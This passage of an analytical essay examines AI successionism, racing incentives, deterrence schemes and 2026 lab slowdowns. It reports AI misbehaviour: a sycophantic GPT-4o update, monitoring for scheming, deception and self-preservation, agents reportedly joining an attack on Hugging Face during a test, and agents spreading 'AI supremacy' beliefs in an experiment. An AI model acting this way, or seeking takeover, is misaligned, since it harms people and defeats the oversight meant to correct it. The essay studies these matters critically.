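If inspectors catch only half of those who cheat, the penalty must exceed 120 to deter Ben and 160 to deter Cora. Regulators cannot observe anyone's takeover value, but they don't need to. As long as a developer thinks a takeover is no better than success, the numerator of the formula cannot exceed W − H, which is 100 here. If cheaters were certain to face it, a penalty of just over 100 would therefore deter Ann, Ben, Cora and everyone between them, at any level of risk.

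But a working superintelligence is worth 100, and few fines could cost a developer that much. A smaller penalty would deter earlier steps, such as secretly assembling the computers, because superintelligence is still distant and uncertain at that stage. No penalty will deter a person who thinks a takeover is vastly better than success. If she values a takeover at a million, a 20% chance of it is worth 200,000 to her.

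Penalties also have to take effect before a takeover, because afterwards there may be nobody left to collect a fine. Tan therefore proposes that developers hand over a large deposit beforehand and lose it if they deploy a system without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. If the prize is 100, the cost is 10 and the risk of disaster is 20%, building without a certificate gains an expected 80 − 10 = 70, ignoring any loss from the disaster itself. A deposit of just over 70 is then enough to deter the developer if losing the deposit is certain. If the developer lost it only when the system proved unsafe, the deposit would have to be more than 350, five times as large.

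Tan calculates that the liability should be twice what a disaster would cost either country if each is to be as cautious as would be best for both. This assumes that the developer pays only if the system is unsafe. Tan concedes that nobody could deposit enough to cover global ruin, but argues that smaller deposits would still help.

Sharing the winnings can also slow a race. In Tan's model, with the same cost and risk, promising the loser 40% of the prize raises the smallest prize worth racing for from 12.5 to 62.5. The loss from a disaster does not affect this result, so the promise should deter Cora as well as Ann if both want money or power. It would do little to deter a successionist whose prize is the successor itself.

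Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, extend Armstrong and colleagues' model to developers who promise to give much of any enormous profit to good causes. Winning then matters less, so every developer can be more careful. They find that firms have most reason to make this promise when the race is most dangerous. But they keep the assumption that a disaster is equally bad for every firm, and sharing profits could backfire if that assumption is false.

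Suppose instead that a successionist values an AI takeover at 0.9, and her own safe victory at 1 if she keeps the winnings but 0.8 if they all go to charity. If she promises half the winnings to charity, a safe victory is worth 0.9 to her, the same as a takeover, so she has no selfish reason to be careful. The promise makes her more careful only if she would rather see charity get the money than see AI take over.

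Limits on computing power constrain developers whatever their values, because a developer without enough chips can't train the system. If each capable organisation has a 5% chance of being willing to go ahead, cutting the number of such organisations from 20 to five lowers the chance that at least one does so from 64% to 23%. The limits would need regular tightening, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power.

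Inspectors also need to see companies' work before it is released. Fudenberg and Koh show that hidden work makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival finds out. If keeping pace with safety means working at half speed, and a rival takes a year to notice the cheating, the cheat gains a lead worth half a year of full-speed work. Outside evaluators who could see unreleased models would shorten that delay. Tan adds that inspections calm a race in its early stages but may provoke a sprint at the end, when a country that is behind learns that its rival is about to win. He would combine inspections with a promise to share the prize.

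Penalties and limits both need somebody to enforce them. An inspector can enforce them whether or not the developer is a successionist, but it matters a great deal if a successionist runs the inspector's own government.

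## Whether successionists have reason to slow down

Some successionists might hold back even without any penalty if they thought a race would produce the wrong successor. Dan, the conditional successionist in the earlier examples, dreads a takeover by machines without feelings as much as Ann dreads any takeover. If he expects a careless race to produce such machines, he has as much reason as she does to fear the race. Whether other successionists should share his fear depends on what kind of AI a race is likely to produce and what they would lose by waiting.

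### The qualities people want in a successor

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), the blogger Scott Alexander tells two stories about AI taking over the galaxy. In the first, humans and AIs live together peacefully for a while, and then robots and cyborgs set off for the stars. Their civilisation has art, political squabbles and monuments to the great robots of the past. In the second, a system that wants only to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. Alexander expects something in between. He might consider it catastrophic or basically fine, depending on what it had in common with each story.

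He would be more willing to accept successors that were conscious, lived as many distinct individuals, cared about art and philosophy, and did not take over by force. Even a paperclip maximiser would study physics, because it helps with making paperclips, but it would have no such reason to make music. To explain his objection to force, he imagines an alien fleet coming to kill humanity, and bets that even Larry Page would want to fight it off. He says that aliens who planned this would not be as superior as they thought.

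Meeting all four conditions is much harder than meeting any one of them. If an AI had a 70% chance of meeting each, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 24% chance of meeting them all. The chances probably aren't independent, since a conscious mind may be more likely to care about art. But Alexander concludes that the kind of AIs he would be comfortable with "won't appear by default".

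He is most confident that humans and AIs will not merge by default. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program playing alone, but now the human adds nothing. Chess is a narrow test, but if the same happens in other kinds of work, the augmented humans whom Sutton counts among the possible successors would not stay competitive for long.

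### What a race would favour

A company racing to build AI gains from making it useful, cheap and early. It has no commercial reason to make the AI conscious or fond of philosophy, unless those qualities come with the useful ones. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano discussed this problem in his 2018 essay "When Is Unaligned AI Morally Valuable?". People who expect AI to turn out well often compare it to children. Christiano thought a comparison to a corporation would be just as accurate, though he considered neither remotely accurate, and he imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of some strange descendant of profit.

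He also distinguished an AI whose own welfare matters from an AI that wants good things. A conscious machine could deserve kindness and still have plans that would ruin the future. He worried that people would confuse the two, especially once companies could build AIs to seem sympathetic. An AI with PepsiCo's goals might then seem more human than humans, and anyone who doubted it would look like a monster.

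In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. One bad update is weak evidence about a future superintelligence, but it suggests that successionists shouldn't judge a possible successor to humanity by how pleasant it is to talk to.

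Other evidence about today's models is not much more useful for choosing a successor. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) mentions a recent proposal to monitor AI systems for seven warning signs, including scheming, deception, self-preservation and unauthorised acquisition of resources. These are good reasons not to trust a system with power now, but humans also scheme and deceive, and a perfectly honest machine might feel nothing. Engineers may also build the eventual successor by methods nobody has invented yet.

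A race might not produce a successor. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and note that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it. To be in control, an AI civilisation would have to notice what was happening around it, decide what to do, act effectively and keep its parts from working against one another. A crowd of competing systems might disrupt farming, trade and government without meeting these conditions. Even an unconditional successionist should count this as a failure, because humanity would have lost control and nothing capable would have replaced it.

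Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a rushed superintelligence to take control and create nothing worthwhile, leaving the galaxies it reshapes empty and lifeless. On the website for their book, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they endorse the idea of one day building minds that surpass humanity. They object to a rushed superintelligence replacing us partly because killing everyone who stands in the way would be monstrous. They also think a superintelligence might not be conscious, and that even a conscious one probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with flourishing minds.

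They therefore disagree with a conditional successionist largely about what will happen, not about what would be good. A review in Lawfare objects that their central thesis is unproven, because nobody knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. These are fair reasons to doubt that AI will kill everyone, but they give no reason to expect that an AI that did so would create anything of value.

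### Christiano's test for a good successor

Christiano called an unaligned AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and aligned AI is worth 100, a good successor must be worth more than 90.

He tentatively guessed that letting an unaligned AI flourish on its own terms would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to align it. He thought further reflection might lower this figure to zero or raise it above 90%. At 25%, the average unaligned AI would be worth about 25 on the same scale. That is far below the value he required, although some AIs might still reach it.

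His example of one that would pass is deliberately far-fetched. Suppose engineers simulate an Earth-like planet and let evolution run until it produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours. They show the inhabitants the real world and let them run it. If every civilisation did this, they would in effect all swap homes, which seems better for everyone than each taking a 10% chance of extinction. A ruthless civilisation could cheat by accepting a new home and keeping its old one, so the engineers should first test whether the simulated people would make the same offer to somebody else. If only one civilisation in ten would make the offer, the engineers would need about ten attempts.

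Christiano also gave a selfish reason for taking part. We may be the simulated people ourselves, and if someone is testing us, being generous could get us out of the simulation.

He admitted that the plan was insane and hopelessly impractical. Still, it makes it plausible that an AI could be a good successor without being "aligned", which he uses narrowly to mean trying to do what its makers want. But the engineers in his story test each candidate far more patiently than a company would if it feared losing a race.

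Some readers replied that beings who passed such a test would in effect be aligned, since we would accept them only because their values resembled ours. Perhaps any condition we could state would be human in some way. One reader of *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, a later analysis of Christiano's essay, suggested that a successor should consider the interests of all sentient beings, then wondered whether even that was too human-centred.

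Whatever conditions a successionist sets, engineers would have to know how to build an AI that meets them. They would need to influence what it values and check that they had succeeded, which is much of what alignment researchers are trying to learn. Alexander similarly says that making a successor we can be proud of takes the same kind of work as making one we can trust to decide humanity's fate. A conditional successionist therefore has good reason to want alignment research to succeed, even if she hopes people will eventually use its results to give up control.

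### Could an unaligned AI be just as good?

Matthew Barnett doubts that aligning AI would make the long-run future much better. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he considers the question from a total utilitarian view, which seeks as much wellbeing as possible, no matter whose it is. An AI with its own preferences can satisfy them just as well as an AI that shares ours. He thinks unaligned AIs would probably be no more alien than aligned ones, since both would learn largely from human data.

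Barnett also thinks consciousness is unlikely to be rare. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, yet their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in both, it may arise naturally in any sufficiently sophisticated mind. Even a civilisation of paperclip makers might enjoy making paperclips, and he doesn't see why that would be less worthy than a person's enjoyment of a luxury watch.

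He also does not think that humans would use the universe especially well. Few people are total utilitarians, and most would rather preserve a wilderness than cover it with data centres full of happy minds. He expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their resources on themselves and their families. The number of conscious machines would then depend mainly on whether they were the cheapest way to produce what people wanted, as it might under unaligned AI. He concludes that alignment could be good or bad by utilitarian standards, but he still supports it because it would protect people alive today.

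The comparison with watches leaves out how much material would be used. A person can enjoy a watch made from a few grams of metal, but a mind that wanted as many paperclips as possible would use up material that could have supported other minds. Even if that mind were intensely happy, its happiness might be a tiny fraction of what the same galaxy could contain.

This matters a great deal if it is much more efficient to create happiness on purpose. Suppose a star's resources yield a thousand times as much happiness when used for that purpose as when happiness is only a by-product. If people devoted just 1% of their stars to creating happy minds, that 1% would produce about ten times as much happiness as the other 99%. A few idealists could then create more happiness than all the ordinary consumers. Barnett could reply that a civilisation of AIs trained on human writing might have idealists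 too. Nobody knows which civilisation would have more of them, or whether they would have any resources to use.

Even if Barnett is right about the average value of the futures unaligned AIs would create, successionists could have good reason to be selective about which AI replaces humanity. Suppose half of all unaligned AIs would create a future worth 100 and the other half a future worth nothing. The average is 50, so anyone who could learn to tell the two kinds apart would want the time to do it.

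### The argument from delay

Successionists who think about the whole universe have a particular reason to be patient. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) began by estimating how many lives would be lost by delaying the settlement of space. Our local supercluster has about 10^13 stars. If the resources around each star could power 10^42 computer operations a second, and simulating a human mind takes 10^17, the supercluster could support 10^38 minds at a time. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives, or about 10^29 a second. Even with only ten billion biological humans around each star, the loss would be more than ten trillion lives a second.

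Bostrom argued against rushing to settle space, even though any delay loses some potential value. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose almost none of that value, while never settling space would lose all of it. He calculated that reducing the risk of such a failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

Barnett objects that people who apply this argument to AI confuse losing the future with handing it to another form of life. If AI replaced humanity, the universe might still be full of minds. This is a good objection to a utilitarian who treats any takeover as equivalent to extinction, but not to a conditional successionist, who thinks some AI civilisations would be worth very little. The reference entry *Astronomical waste* notes that writers now typically use Bostrom's phrase for failed or flawed expansion,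 which would include a galaxy of paperclips, rather than for delayed expansion.

Suppose a worthy successor would flourish for a billion years, and its future is worth *V*. Any other outcome is worth nothing. Racing gives a 30% chance of getting a worthy successor, while waiting ten years raises the chance to 40%. These percentages are invented for the example. The expected values are:

Racing: 0.3V

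Waiting: 0.4V × (1 − 10 / 1,000,000,000)

The ten-year delay loses one part in a hundred million of the successor's future, while the extra care adds ten percentage points to the chance of having that future. The expected gain is 25 million times the expected loss. A successionist with these beliefs should be willing to wait up to 250 million years for the better odds. To justify a ten-year wait, the extra care would need to raise the chance of success by only about three in a billion.

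### What could defeat it

The argument is weaker than the huge ratio makes it look, because the ratio reflects only what is lost by starting late. Ten years of waiting might not raise the chance of a worthy successor at all. In 2018 Christiano thought people had put very little effort into working out which AIs would make good successors, even compared with their effort on alignment. If people spent the decade arguing about the pause itself, the chance might still be 30% at the end.

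The delay might also become permanent. Governments that had learnt to stop superintelligence could decide to keep doing so. If a successionist thinks a permanently human future is worth nothing, waiting is still better for her as long as the chance of a permanent ban is below 25%. If she thinks that future is worth a fifth as much as a worthy successor's, she can tolerate a 50% chance. If she thinks it is worth at least three-tenths as much, the possibility of a permanent ban gives her no reason to race.

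One of Barnett's readers argued that a total utilitarian should support alignment and perhaps a pause, because humanity could still hand over control later if AIs turned out to deserve it. Barnett answered that this favours the human species' values for no good reason, since the people who wait will die of old age and be replaced by another generation anyway. But that generation could still choose to hand over control, whereas people ruled by an unworthy AI could not take it back. A successionist has less reason to keep this option open if she expects humans never to use it.

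A nuclear war, an engineered plague or another disaster could destroy civilisation during the wait, leaving nothing for humans or machines to inherit. In the example, waiting is the worse choice only if this risk is above about 2.8% a year. At that rate, civilisation would have about a 6% chance of lasting a century, much lower than most people would estimate when considering only dangers other than AI.

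A delay could backfire if only careful developers took part and careless ones kept building. The chance of a worthy successor might then fall from, say, 30% to 20%, and waiting longer would not make up for that. The argument is therefore much stronger for a treaty that binds everyone than for one company stopping alone.

Someone who cares mainly about people now alive may also reject the argument. At the present rate, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay, and AI might have saved some of them. Bostrom acknowledged in 2003 that anyone who counts only the people who will exist anyway must weigh speed against safety. But this is a humanist's reason to hurry, and successionists can't consistently use it to oppose a pause if they ask people to take the point of view of the universe when humanity's survival is at stake.

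The argument also fails for an unconditional successionist, because almost any capable AI would satisfy him. If racing gives him a 99% chance of getting what he wants, a safer process can add at most one percentage point. Starting ten years late would lose him very little of a vast future, so the delay itself gives him almost no reason to rush. But he should fear a permanent ban, because even a 1% chance of one carries an expected loss a million times larger than the loss from the delay.

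### What Faggella wants governments to do

Daniel Faggella does not want companies or countries to race to build what he calls a worthy successor. In an essay for Emerj, his market-research firm, he urges humanity to agree on what it should turn itself into and how to reach a posthuman future without violent competition. He also proposes steps that business and government leaders could take to reduce the danger of war. He says he has been making this appeal since 2013.

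In the twelfth episode of a series on governing artificial general intelligence, on his podcast *The Trajectory*, Faggella interviewed Aza Raskin, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, about the need for new global coordination. The interview alone does not show that Faggella agrees with Raskin, but he told *Wired* in 2025 that his San Francisco symposium was, if anything, an effort to slow AI down and make sure it was going in the right direction.

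This is consistent with the rest of his philosophy, because someone who sets such demanding conditions for a successor should be appalled at losing the universe to the first AI product that works. Humanists could campaign for the same treaty, at least for a while.

Faggella wants the global discussion to lead eventually to a successor, while many humanists would want to keep the treaty in force indefinitely. Somebody would also have to certify that an AI was worthy to succeed humanity, and each government might prefer one that had learnt from its own culture. Most people might reject any successor. A successor would, almost by definition, be outside human control, and a majority of American adults in the Future of Life Institute's survey opposed superhuman AI that humans couldn't control.

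### Where successionists part over policy

Conditional and unconditional successionists have reason to support quite different policies now, even though they may sound alike when they talk about the distant future. The table assumes that both groups act consistently on their long-term values and have no personal stake in an AI company.

| Policy | Humanist | Conditional successionist | Unconditional successionist |
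|---|---|---|---|
| A ten-year slowdown that binds everyone | For | For, if people use the time to learn what to build | Against, if it might become permanent |
| Alignment research | For | For, because it could help engineers build the right successor | Against, if it would keep humans in charge |
| Research on machine consciousness | For, to avoid mistreating machines | For, because the choice may depend on it | Indifferent |
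| A permanent ban on superintelligence | Often for | Against, unless a worthy successor seems impossible | Against |
| Preventing nuclear war and engineered plagues | For | For | For |

A conditional successionist supports a slowdown only while she doubts that the AI about to take over meets her conditions. Dan, for example, would accept hardly more risk than Ann while he doubted that the machines would be conscious and flourishing, but far more once he was fairly sure they would be. An engineer who has convinced himself that his company's next model will be wise and happy may therefore act much like an unconditional successionist. It would be reasonable to ask him how he knows, and what test result would make him postpone the launch.

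## Whether the belief causes racing or excuses it

An engineer who expects his company's next model to be a wise and happy successor to humanity may have gone into AI to build one, in which case his belief may help cause the race. He may instead have come to the belief after years of building something he feared, and it may be his excuse for taking part. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher in Prague, argued for the second explanation in October 2025 in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*.

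### How the belief could ease a conscience

Kulveit begins with AI developers who know the basic argument that AI could escape human control but speed up the technology anyway. This conflict is uncomfortable because almost everyone wants to be the hero of their own story. Psychologists call the discomfort cognitive dissonance. Kulveit explains it with predictive processing, a theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and tries to reduce its errors. Two beliefs that lead to contradictory predictions also produce an error, and people welcome an idea that removes it, whether or not the idea is true.

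Kulveit describes four other sources of discomfort, which can affect people who have never trained a model. People are sad to imagine machines outdoing them at everything they are proud of, and they dread the thought of extinction. They also want to be on the winning side. A few centuries of useful inventions have taught them that progress is good, which clashes with the warning that AI might kill them. He expects the discomfort to be strongest among people close to the development of advanced AI, and to grow as such AI gets nearer.

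Successionism helps with all of these. If AI is humanity's rightful heir, the engineers who build it are heroes on the winning side, progress is still good, and some of what matters will survive the end of humanity.

Kulveit thinks people put the ideology together from older ideas. Contempt for humanity, or guilt about how people treat animals, makes the loss of humanity seem less tragic. The fight against racism inspired the charge that favoring humans is speciesist, and Moravec's term "mind children" presented the machines as our descendants. The claim that succession is inevitable makes defeat seem like destiny. Kulveit also sees the influence of the Italian Futurists, who celebrated speed and violence, and points out that Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" borrows from their founder, Filippo Marinetti. The manifesto is a poor example of successionism, though, because Andreessen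 expects people to stay in charge.

Rudolf Laine attributes successionism more to culture than to guilt. In San Francisco, he writes, almost everything human looks broken, from the streets to the local government, while gleaming driverless cars go by. He adds that many of the people who build AI were mathematically gifted children who found mathematics purer than the human world. If Laine is right, some engineers were inclined toward successionism before any AI company hired them, so the belief is less likely to be just an excuse for their work.

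### Does the explanation prove too much?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, replied that one could write a very similar essay about belief in AI safety. Such an essay might draw on the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that people enjoy feeling they know an enormously important secret. It might also draw on a comment by one of Kulveit's readers, who wondered whether a very high estimate of the chance of doom might be the comfortable belief for him, because more bad news would hardly hurt and a failure to save the world would not really be his fault.

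Ngo also thought it bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. He compared the essay to a course on cognitive biases that kept using Republicans as its main example. Kulveit conceded that he should have given several examples, and said he had similar worries about belief in doom. But he has found that readers miss the point of an abstract explanation without an example.

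Ngo's complaint is fair, because a motive for believing something is not evidence that it is false. A man may believe his wife is faithful because he could not bear the alternative, and he may well be right. Kulveit says at the start that he will set aside whether successionism is true, but he also calls it false and dangerous, and leaves most of the arguments for that to an appendix.

Another reader worried that this kind of explanation would discredit nearly all beliefs, because someone could say of almost any view that people hold it to relieve discomfort and did not reach it by a reliable process. Kulveit answered that he doesn't think most ideas spread this way. People learn to stop at red lights, for example, because the rule is useful. Successionism doesn't help anyone predict what they will observe or coordinate with other people, so he thinks its spread needs another explanation.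 He added that in ethics and long-range forecasting, people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, so they tend to pick the one that suits what they already believe.

This reply defends beliefs about red lights but not humanism, which doesn't predict observations either and is also comfortable for humans to believe. Kulveit's better argument is that hardly any philosophers endorse the kinds of successionism he describes, and that those who examine the reasons for it find clear mistakes. Shiller's paper is an exception to the first point, and its mistakes, if it has any, are not obvious. Kulveit's explanation is much more convincing when applied to someone who repeats a slogan about cosmic destiny than to someone who can answer objections.

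Some successionists may not feel the discomfort. One reader suggested that most of them assume progress is good and never think seriously about what could go wrong. Another defended a successionist argument and mentioned not working in AI, and so having no career to excuse. Kulveit could say that people outside AI also fear extinction or being on the losing side, but guilt about building AI can't have persuaded them.

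### Can AI systems spread it?

Kulveit thinks chatbots may help spread successionist ideas. A chatbot personality that claims to be conscious may persuade users to protect it and share its messages, so such personalities tend to survive wherever nobody moderates them. Companies counter this by training their models to seem harmless and often to deny being conscious. He therefore expects softer talk of "partnership" and "cosmic evolution" more often than open calls to replace humanity.

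*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) has since tested part of this by having six AI agents work together on a coding project, one of which was given a belief and told to spread it. The researchers counted another agent as converted if its own memory file clearly promoted the belief at the end. "AI supremacy", the view that AI systems should be liberated and dominate humans, spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash and two other models, but not among those running GPT-5.4 or either of two Claude models. The view that AIs may deserve moral consideration spread more widely, including to models that had resisted AI supremacy.

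The researchers also passed beliefs along chains of agents that met briefly and afterwards remembered only what they had saved in files. Many of the beliefs became weaker along the way. A call for agents to write down their stance on AI rights became a promise to treat the next mind as real. In one chain, a belief in AI supremacy became an offer to write monitoring scripts. The strong versions lasted longer when the message included an instruction to copy it word for word.

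This fits Kulveit's guess that softer versions spread more easily, at least between machines. But Papadopoulos and colleagues did not test whether the agents could persuade people. They also had another AI refine the messages over many rounds until they spread well, so the results don't show how often such beliefs would arise on their own. Concern for AI welfare also isn't successionism, since plenty of humanists share it.

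A brief warning about self-spreading ideas made the coding agents almost immune to them. Kulveit similarly hopes that people who know they are under pressure to find a comforting story will be harder to win over. One experiment on software gives little reason to expect people to be as easy to protect.

### How to tell a cause from an excuse

Neither Kulveit nor the readers who disagree with him give data on whether people become successionists before or after they start building AI. The histories of well-known successionists help only a little. Jürgen Schmidhuber says that since he was about 15 he has wanted to build an AI smarter than himself and then retire. That suggests his ambition came before his career, but this is his own recollection, and a teenager can want to build a brilliant machine without wanting it to replace anyone. Richard Sutton gave his talk on succession after about four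 decades in AI, but he may have held the view long before that.

It would also be useful to know whether successionism is more common among people who work on AI capabilities than among other researchers. Kulveit's explanation predicts that it is, but so does the opposite explanation, because successionists might choose that work.

Resignations could produce the same pattern. Suppose 1,000 people join a laboratory and 40 of them are successionists. Over five years 600 of the others resign, many because the work frightens them, and all the successionists stay. The share of successionists rises from 4% to 10% without anyone changing their mind. To rule this out, researchers would have to question the same people when they were hired and again some years later, including those who had left.

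It would be most informative to compare people who agree about the risk. Ann and Cora, the humanist and the successionist in the earlier examples, both put the chance of a takeover at 20%, but only Cora would build if she had no rivals. If real successionists and humanists with the same estimate made the same choices about testing and delay, the belief would probably have little effect beyond making some of them feel better. It would be especially interesting to know what people do after they stop being successionists. Someone whose racing depended on the belief might resign or ask for more safety tests, while someone who had used it as an excuse could find another one and go on as before.

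A belief adopted as an excuse can also prolong the behaviour it excuses. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that slavery led to racism, not the other way round, because planters wanted cheap labour and justified it afterwards. Even if he was right, the justification then helped to keep slavery going for generations. Similarly, an engineer who feels guilty about his work might adopt successionism to ease his guilt, and then stay in a job he would otherwise have left.

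### The reasons laboratories give

The heads of the leading laboratories do not say that they are building humanity's replacement. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gives his reasons for building AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He also argues that authoritarian powers might get AI instead if companies like his refused to build it. He adds that a careful company can make its rivals compete on safety.

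In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the people who build it can change the odds. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. In January, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz had criticised an earlier essay by Amodei, which he read as a commitment to race because others would go ahead regardless.

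None of these reasons requires a favourable view of a takeover. Cures for disease make success more valuable, and fear of an authoritarian victory makes a rival's success less valuable. Developers who are confident in their own methods may expect the risk to be lower if they take part. In the earlier example, Ann dreads a takeover but still chose to race when a rival was certain to build anyway, and she could give every one of these reasons.

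The reasons AI company leaders give for racing may still be excuses. Kulveit lists several such reasons, including the claim that it is better for "the good guys" to build AI first, as more popular ways than successionism of relieving the same discomfort. A man who runs an AI company has an interest in concluding that the world is safer with him in the race. But if his stated reasons are not the real ones, the most likely alternatives are money, fame and the pleasure of solving hard problems, and those don't require him to accept humanity's replacement either.

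### What they did in 2026

In his September essay, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* reports that the idea had not persuaded him in 2023, because models were then too limited for serious study of problems like deception or loss of control. He said he changed his mind because AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and because in July about 700 OpenAI agents had joined in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during what was supposed to be an isolated test. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that even "an extra year or two", if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

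In response, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. They did not all mean the same thing by a slower pace. Elon Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public would do little to prevent an AI takeover that began inside a laboratory.

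Many people below chief executive wanted a slower pace too. According to Fudenberg and Koh, by 24 September more than 1,300 computer scientists had signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter associated with employees of the leading laboratories. The signatories urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down. Kulveit would expect such employees to feel the strongest pull towards a comforting ideology, but these employees asked for help in slowing down. We can't tell from the letter how many of their colleagues disagreed, and a conditional successionist could have signed it without contradicting their own view.

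OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. The company later said the pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It also complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards.

On 30 November Anthropic announced a delay of its own. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. No accident prompted the decision, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Dozens of engineers had already moved from making models more capable to safety and security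 work, and more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei admitted that they would make up some of the lost time.

The same day, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they said the company would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Altman wrote in a post about it that he loved technological acceleration but loved people more.

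### How much is left for successionism to explain?

Taken at face value, that promise rules out successionism as company policy, since a successionist would see no reason to give up superintelligence to keep humans in charge. But making it requires no sacrifice until somebody has to keep it. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a longer Chinese version of the outlet's report, notes that OpenAI did not say what should happen to a company that broke the rules. A chief executive who welcomed humanity's replacement would also have strong reasons not to say so.

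Pauses are better evidence than promises of how much someone dreads a takeover, but short pauses are still weak evidence. Suppose that Ann and Cora are both going to build, and that waiting six weeks would cut the risk of a takeover from 20% to 15%. If both value success at 100, the wait is worth 55 points to Ann, who values a takeover at −1000, and 5 points to Cora, who values it at 0. Cora gains from waiting because she prefers success to a takeover, so she would also pause if she gave up less than 5 points by doing so. A pause is therefore stronger evidence of dread when a company gives up more by waiting.

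It is hard to tell how much Anthropic gave up. Its shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, but they also joined a major stock index that day. Less than two weeks earlier, the company had raised $81.3 billion by selling shares. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, argues that slowing down suits the AI labs because each new model costs so much more than the last. Critics have long accused Anthropic of wanting rules that would hold back its competitors. A commercial motive alone could therefore explain much of both the slowdown and the racing.

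Even so, the events of 2026 are hard to reconcile with the idea that successionism drives the leading companies. Amodei raced while he thought others would go ahead regardless, and called for a slowdown when he thought the danger had grown and rivals might agree to one. Ann would have done the same. Laboratory leaders can make such a shift without changing their values or even caring about humanity. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the wish to stay in business can be enough to make firms hold back, and they are more willing to if they are patient or if safety research advances faster.

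Successionism is barely needed to explain why companies race. If everyone who welcomed replacement resigned, those who remained would still have rivals, investors and diseases they hoped to cure. But the belief might affect individual decisions, such as whether an engineer reports a worrying result or an owner accepts a slightly higher risk. Press reports about pauses would not reveal these effects.

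Opposition to a slowdown is weak evidence of successionism too. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disagrees with Amodei and Altman about the need for one, but his company sells chips to AI developers, who would buy fewer during a slowdown. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI division, has said that people must never accept handing society over to AI, yet Meta is still in the race.

A mandatory slowdown would make developers' motives easier to see. At present a developer can say that a rival would get there first, and companies that agree to slow down together may be breaking competition law. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. If a law bound every company and inspectors could check that they obeyed it, nobody could cite a rival's recklessness as a reason to hurry. Developers who still wanted to build at the same level of risk would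 have to give some other reason, and a few might turn out to be successionists.
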